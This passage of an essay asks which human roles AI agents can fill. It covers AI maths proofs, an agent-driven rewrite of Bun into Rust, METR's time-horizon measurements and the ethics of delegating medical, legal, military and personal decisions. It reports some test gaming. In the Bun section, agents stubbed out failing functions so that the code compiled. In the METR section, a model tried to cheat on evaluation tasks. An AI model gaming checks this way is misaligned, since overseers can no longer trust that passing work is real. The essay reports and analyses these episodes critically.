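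Software can do part of the checking. Lean, a programming language for proofs, lets a computer verify every step, so nobody has to trust the model or the company about those steps. Infobae reported in late November that about 42 per cent of the main results had such a check. A person still has to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one the manuscript claims to prove. Lean also does not show whether the result is new or whose ideas it uses.

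OpenAI calls the remaining manuscripts "raw research data" and warns that some may be wrong. The warning is honest, but it leaves much of the checking to people who didn't ask for the job. It also changes who benefits from the asymmetry of credit and blame. A scientist who publishes one false proof may damage her reputation for years, while a company that publishes hundreds of claims at once gets attention for the best and can withdraw the failures one by one when fewer people are watching. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model could not solve, which would help others judge how much credit the successes deserve.

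OpenAI released the manuscripts under an open-source licence, which normally gives people permission that a copyright owner could refuse. If no human wrote enough of a manuscript, the company may have no copyright to license under American law. The company would still be the one to withdraw the manuscript if the proof failed.

An author usually has to explain a proof as well as correct it. One senior mathematician found that the model had apparently solved one of his favourite problems, but the paper was so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it. He could have asked a human author what the main idea was. OpenAI is planning workshops and conferences to help people understand the results, and promises better explanations in future releases. Mathematicians who work out for themselves why one of these proofs succeeds will have earned credit for the explanation, even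 though the proof came from a machine.

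## Which human roles can a machine fill?

AI agents can now do a lot of work that used to take skilled people days or months. They do best when a computer can check the result, and much worse when a person has to judge its quality. For some roles, though, it also matters who does the work. Ana's debtor probably wouldn't mind software calculating what he owed, but he might mind very much if it decided whether to switch off his ventilator.

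### Half a million lines of code

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had been making it crash. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) says that the old version had 535,496 lines of code and that the translation took 11 days. At the busiest times, about 64 copies of an Anthropic model worked at once and wrote 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The computing would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

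Sumner, the only engineer in charge, decided that the translation was worth trying and that the agents should copy the old program closely instead of improving it. He spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and tested the method on three files before using it on all 1,448. After that he mostly watched the output and corrected the process. When agents began to undo one another's work, he had their instructions changed. When he asked for code without compiler errors, some agents replaced the faulty functions with empty ones, and he had to stop that too. At the end he checked that the tests were really running, tried the program himself and accepted the new version.

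The agents had a more complete definition of success than most jobs provide. The old program showed what the new one should do, and an existing set of tests made over a million checks. Even so, the new version introduced 19 known faults, which Sumner says his team has fixed.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in making the story sound impressive, but some of it is easy to verify. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so the new Bun is in everyday use. This doesn't show how easy the code will be to maintain. If it proves difficult, users will complain to Sumner's team.

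### How long a task can an AI agent finish?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares them with people using a "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines this as the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. If a model succeeds at half the tasks that take a person four hours, its horizon is four hours, however quickly it works.

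The latest horizon estimates are unreliable, partly because METR had too few long tasks. It estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder.

Cheating is the other problem. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model tried to cheat on some tasks. METR (2026) gives a horizon of about 11 hours if these attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The choice between them matters because a model that cheats has satisfied the test without doing what the tester wanted.

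In November METR published new results that included longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, says that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. Models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

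Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's time horizons greatly overstate what AI agents can do in real workplaces. OpenAI's own figures support him. Its agents now complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By METR's definition, the agents' horizon for this work would probably be two or three hours. But both rates have risen quickly, from 23 and 13 per cent in March, and staff may have been giving the agents harder tasks as the models improved.

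Success rates also vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring the training of models but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run them. Another research organisation, Epoch AI, tried six models on its own employees' work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them rank highest on its general index of AI capabilities.

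### What Anthropic means by "leads"

In September Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure comes from a six-level scale. At "leads", the second-highest level, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. At the highest level, AI would find a problem, solve it and put the solution into use without human involvement. Anthropic says none of its work has reached that level.

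Claude "leads" in roughly the sense that Ana's agent led the collection of her invoice. In both cases, someone else chose the goal and was supposed to supervise. The company also produced the figure from its staff's messages and other internal records, and it sells the product it was rating.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, an outside group, examined internal data at Anthropic between August and October. Staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI's help, not through fully autonomous contributions. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, but called the estimate very uncertain. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

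Researchers at OpenAI similarly said that people had come up with most of the key ideas behind the company's recent models and were still better than AI at choosing which ideas to pursue. One of them was not at all sure that this would last.

### Two unanswered research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents have to make those choices themselves. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers, so the answers weren't online, and gave it to an agent that used Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers asked the papers' original authors to grade the results as they would a conference submission.

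The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. They didn't get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, though most of the researchers' colleagues had expected them to. But the original authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents started with sensible ideas, much like the authors' own, but abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats when they should have started again.

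People chose the questions, set the budgets and judged the results. During the work they also fixed a bug in the software around the model, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The bug fix was routine maintenance, but a supervisor who cared about the result would also have told the agents to return to their better ideas.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading. They might also have preferred their own approach to the problem. However, one experiment, repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, which may do better.

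### Deciding for a patient

Better research by AI would remove the complaint about those papers, since people mainly want research to produce true and useful findings. Other roles may be different. Suppose a woman is unconscious after a stroke and left no instructions, and her doctors need to know whether she would want to stay on a ventilator. They will probably ask her husband.

A husband who must choose treatment for his wife when she cannot may well guess wrong about what she would want. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and other surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly only 68 per cent of the time. In 2024 Brian Earp, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a "personalised patient preference predictor", a language model further trained on material from the patient's own life, such as her past treatment decisions. Earlier proposals would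 have based the prediction on what people of her age and background generally want. Critics objected that this ignored her own values, and the personalised version is meant to answer them. It might also ease her husband's burden in making the decision.

Even software that perfectly predicted a woman's choices might not be able to take her husband's place in deciding for her. Some people want their spouse to decide because of their relationship, knowing that the spouse might choose differently than they would. And if the woman had never made up her mind about living with a severe disability, there may be nothing to predict. Someone else then has to decide, and her husband has a claim to do so that software lacks.

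A defender of the predictor can reply that the role exists for the patient's benefit. If she would have wanted to die and her husband can't bear to let her go, giving him the decision puts his needs before hers. She could also settle the matter in advance by leaving written instructions for her doctors to follow the predictor. This reply is convincing when she has left such instructions, because the predictor then has her authority, just as her husband would if she had named him. If she hasn't, it would be better for him to consult the predictor than for it to replace him. If he disagreed with it, he would at least have to ask himself why.

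It would also be hard to know whether the predictor was perfect. The studies of human surrogates presented imaginary situations to patients who could still answer, and someone's answer to a questionnaire may differ from what she would want on a ventilator.

### Holding public office

The sociologist Max Weber compared a well-developed bureaucracy to a machine. His ideal civil servant carries out a superior's order as though he agreed with it. If that is what we want from officials, an actual machine seems even better. It could treat all applicants alike, refuse bribes and clear a backlog of benefit claims overnight.

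Schmitz and Bryson argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) that even Weber's bureaucracy depends on its officials being human. An official has to put her duties before her own interests and opinions, and the institution uses rewards and penalties to get her to do this. As with Ana's clerk, these work because she has something to lose, and a machine has nothing to lose.

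Schmitz and Bryson also think public services benefit from officials' moral differences. Strict and lenient officials correct each other's tendencies over time, and some officials question bad instructions or report wrongdoing. This point comes from the political theorist Bernardo Zacka. Schmitz and Bryson worry that widespread use of AI would reduce this variety, which might make it easier for a government to carry out an extreme policy.

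People disagree about what good conduct is, so someone must be accountable for a machine's decisions even if the machine behaves well without the threat of penalties. If a statute gives a benefit to anyone with a "serious" disability, somebody has to decide what counts as serious. A machine can apply one interpretation perfectly, and a government could preserve some variety by using several different models, but the public needs to be able to challenge whoever chose the interpretation. Schmitz and Bryson accept AI in public offices if people remain clearly accountable, the staff who use it can check that it is working, and it doesn't make the institution worse at carrying out the law or providing long-term stability. Under these conditions, a machine could do most of an official's work without holding the office.

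Even if a program could predict every decision of a court, its predictions would have no more legal force than a barrister's, because only a court has the authority to sentence someone. Lawmakers could give the program that authority, and computers already decide speeding fines in some countries. But the defendant would still not have a person listen to him and weigh what he said. Few drivers would miss this over a speeding fine. A man facing four years in prison probably would, although if he were innocent he might reasonably prefer an accurate machine to an attentive judge who got it wrong.

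### Killing in war

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that armed robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot would not shoot out of fear or take revenge for a dead friend. If robots killed fewer civilians as a result, that would be a strong reason to use them.

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser gave two arguments against autonomous weapons. The first was that moral judgement isn't a matter of following a list of rules, so a robot could not reproduce it. This is less persuasive against systems that learn from examples, since nobody writes them a list of rules. The second was that even if a robot made all the right decisions, it could not make them for the right reasons.

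Purves and his colleagues think that a decision to kill should come from someone who recognises the moral reasons for and against it. They illustrate this with a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity. He obeys the rules and kills only soldiers he is allowed to kill, but we would still find something wrong with what he does and would rather send someone else. An autonomous weapon doesn't hate anybody, but it is like a soldier who doesn't care whether the people he shoots live or die.

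One could reply that the reasons belong to the commander. If the weapon is only an instrument, it doesn't need reasons of its own any more than a rifle does, and a commander who uses it to stop an invasion may have excellent reasons. Like the commander, an artillery officer doesn't see the people he kills, and we don't conclude that he kills them for no reason.

This reply works well when a commander sends a weapon against a particular column of tanks that afternoon, but less well when she tells it to patrol a region for a month and attack whatever it classifies as hostile. She has reasons for the patrol, but when the weapon kills a particular man in the third week, nobody has considered whether he should die. So the argument from right reasons is a better case for keeping a weapon's orders narrow than for ruling out autonomous weapons altogether.

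The objection that autonomous weapons cannot act from the right motives also has to be weighed against results. If such a weapon killed half as many civilians as soldiers would, it would be hard to explain to the victims' families why soldiers with better motives should have fought instead. Purves and his colleagues may have found a real reason against these weapons, but it is sometimes too weak to settle whether to use them.

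### Apologising and promising

Ana still owes her debtor an apology, and the AI agent could write it, probably better than she would. People who apologise for themselves often make excuses or wait too long, while the agent could send a frank, well-judged letter within a minute.

But if it sent the letter without her knowledge, she wouldn't have apologised. A person who apologises admits that she did something wrong, or that she has to answer for something that went wrong. Ana can't admit anything in a letter she knows nothing about. The debtor might be satisfied when he read it, but if he later found out that she hadn't known about it, he could rightly feel that he had forgiven her too soon.

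A representative can apologise for someone else, as Jason Kwon could for OpenAI at the Australian inquiry. Ana could also authorise her agent to apologise for her whenever it finds an error in an invoice. This seems fine for small errors. We already accept automatic apologies for late trains, which show that the railway company acknowledges the delay, and few passengers expect more. But the debtor wants Ana to recognise what happened to him in particular, and she can't do that through a general instruction she gave in advance. Kwon, by contrast, could listen to the complaints and change his answer because of them, and OpenAI could learn from what he heard. Ana can still ask the agent for a draft, read it and send it if she means it.

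Promises are easier to delegate, at least in business. If the agent agrees that the debtor can pay in three instalments, he can probably hold Ana's firm to it. He needs a reliable arrangement, and it doesn't matter to him whether anyone at the firm thought about him while making it.

Private promises are different, because a machine can't make them on a person's behalf. Suppose a father lets an AI assistant answer his messages, and it tells his daughter that he will come to her school play. He never sees the exchange and doesn't come. He hasn't broken a promise, because he never made one, but his daughter has good reason to be hurt by that explanation. She thought he had considered her play and decided to be there. The assistant could have put the play in his calendar and reminded him about it, but it couldn't have made that decision for him.

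### A proposed test

These cases suggest asking whether a role is valuable for its result, for the judgement behind it, or for a particular person's standing to act.

| What matters | Example | What a machine would need |
|---|---|---|
| The result | Translating Bun into Rust | To do the task reliably |
| The judgement behind it | Deciding whether a man should die | To recognise and act on moral reasons |
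| Someone's standing to act | Apologising for one's own wrong | Authority from someone able to give it, which is sometimes nobody |

Judgement matters for different reasons in different roles. Kirgis and colleagues' agents lacked judgement about research, but such judgement is valuable mostly because it leads to good research. If an agent's strange hunches kept producing important discoveries, nobody would insist on better hunches. In war and in court, however, we may care that someone weighed the reasons even if the outcome would have been the same otherwise.

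The test also shows where better AI would make a difference. More capable models will be able to fill more of the roles valued for their results. They might one day fill some that depend on judgement, if they come to respond to moral reasons, though a record of correct decisions would not prove that they do. Greater ability alone does not give a machine standing. A patient can authorize a predictor to speak for her, and lawmakers can authorize a program to issue fines, but nobody can make an assistant the one who wronged Ana's debtor.

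Most roles combine all of these. Officials who handle benefit claims must decide them correctly, use judgement in unusual cases and have lawful authority. The test is therefore more useful for separating a role into its parts than for deciding whether a machine may fill the whole role.

It also assumes that we can separate the result from who produced it, which is not always possible. A volunteer might visit a lonely widower every Thursday, for example. The intended result seems to be that he is less lonely, and a talking machine might achieve this, as measured by a questionnaire. But part of what makes him less lonely is that someone chose to spend her afternoon with him. If that is part of the result, a machine cannot produce it, and it makes no sense to ask whether a perfect performance by the machine would be good enough. If it isn't, we have to say that he would be just as well off with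 a machine, even if he believed it was a person. Both answers are hard to accept, and the widower might give a different one depending on whether the alternative was a human visitor or nobody.
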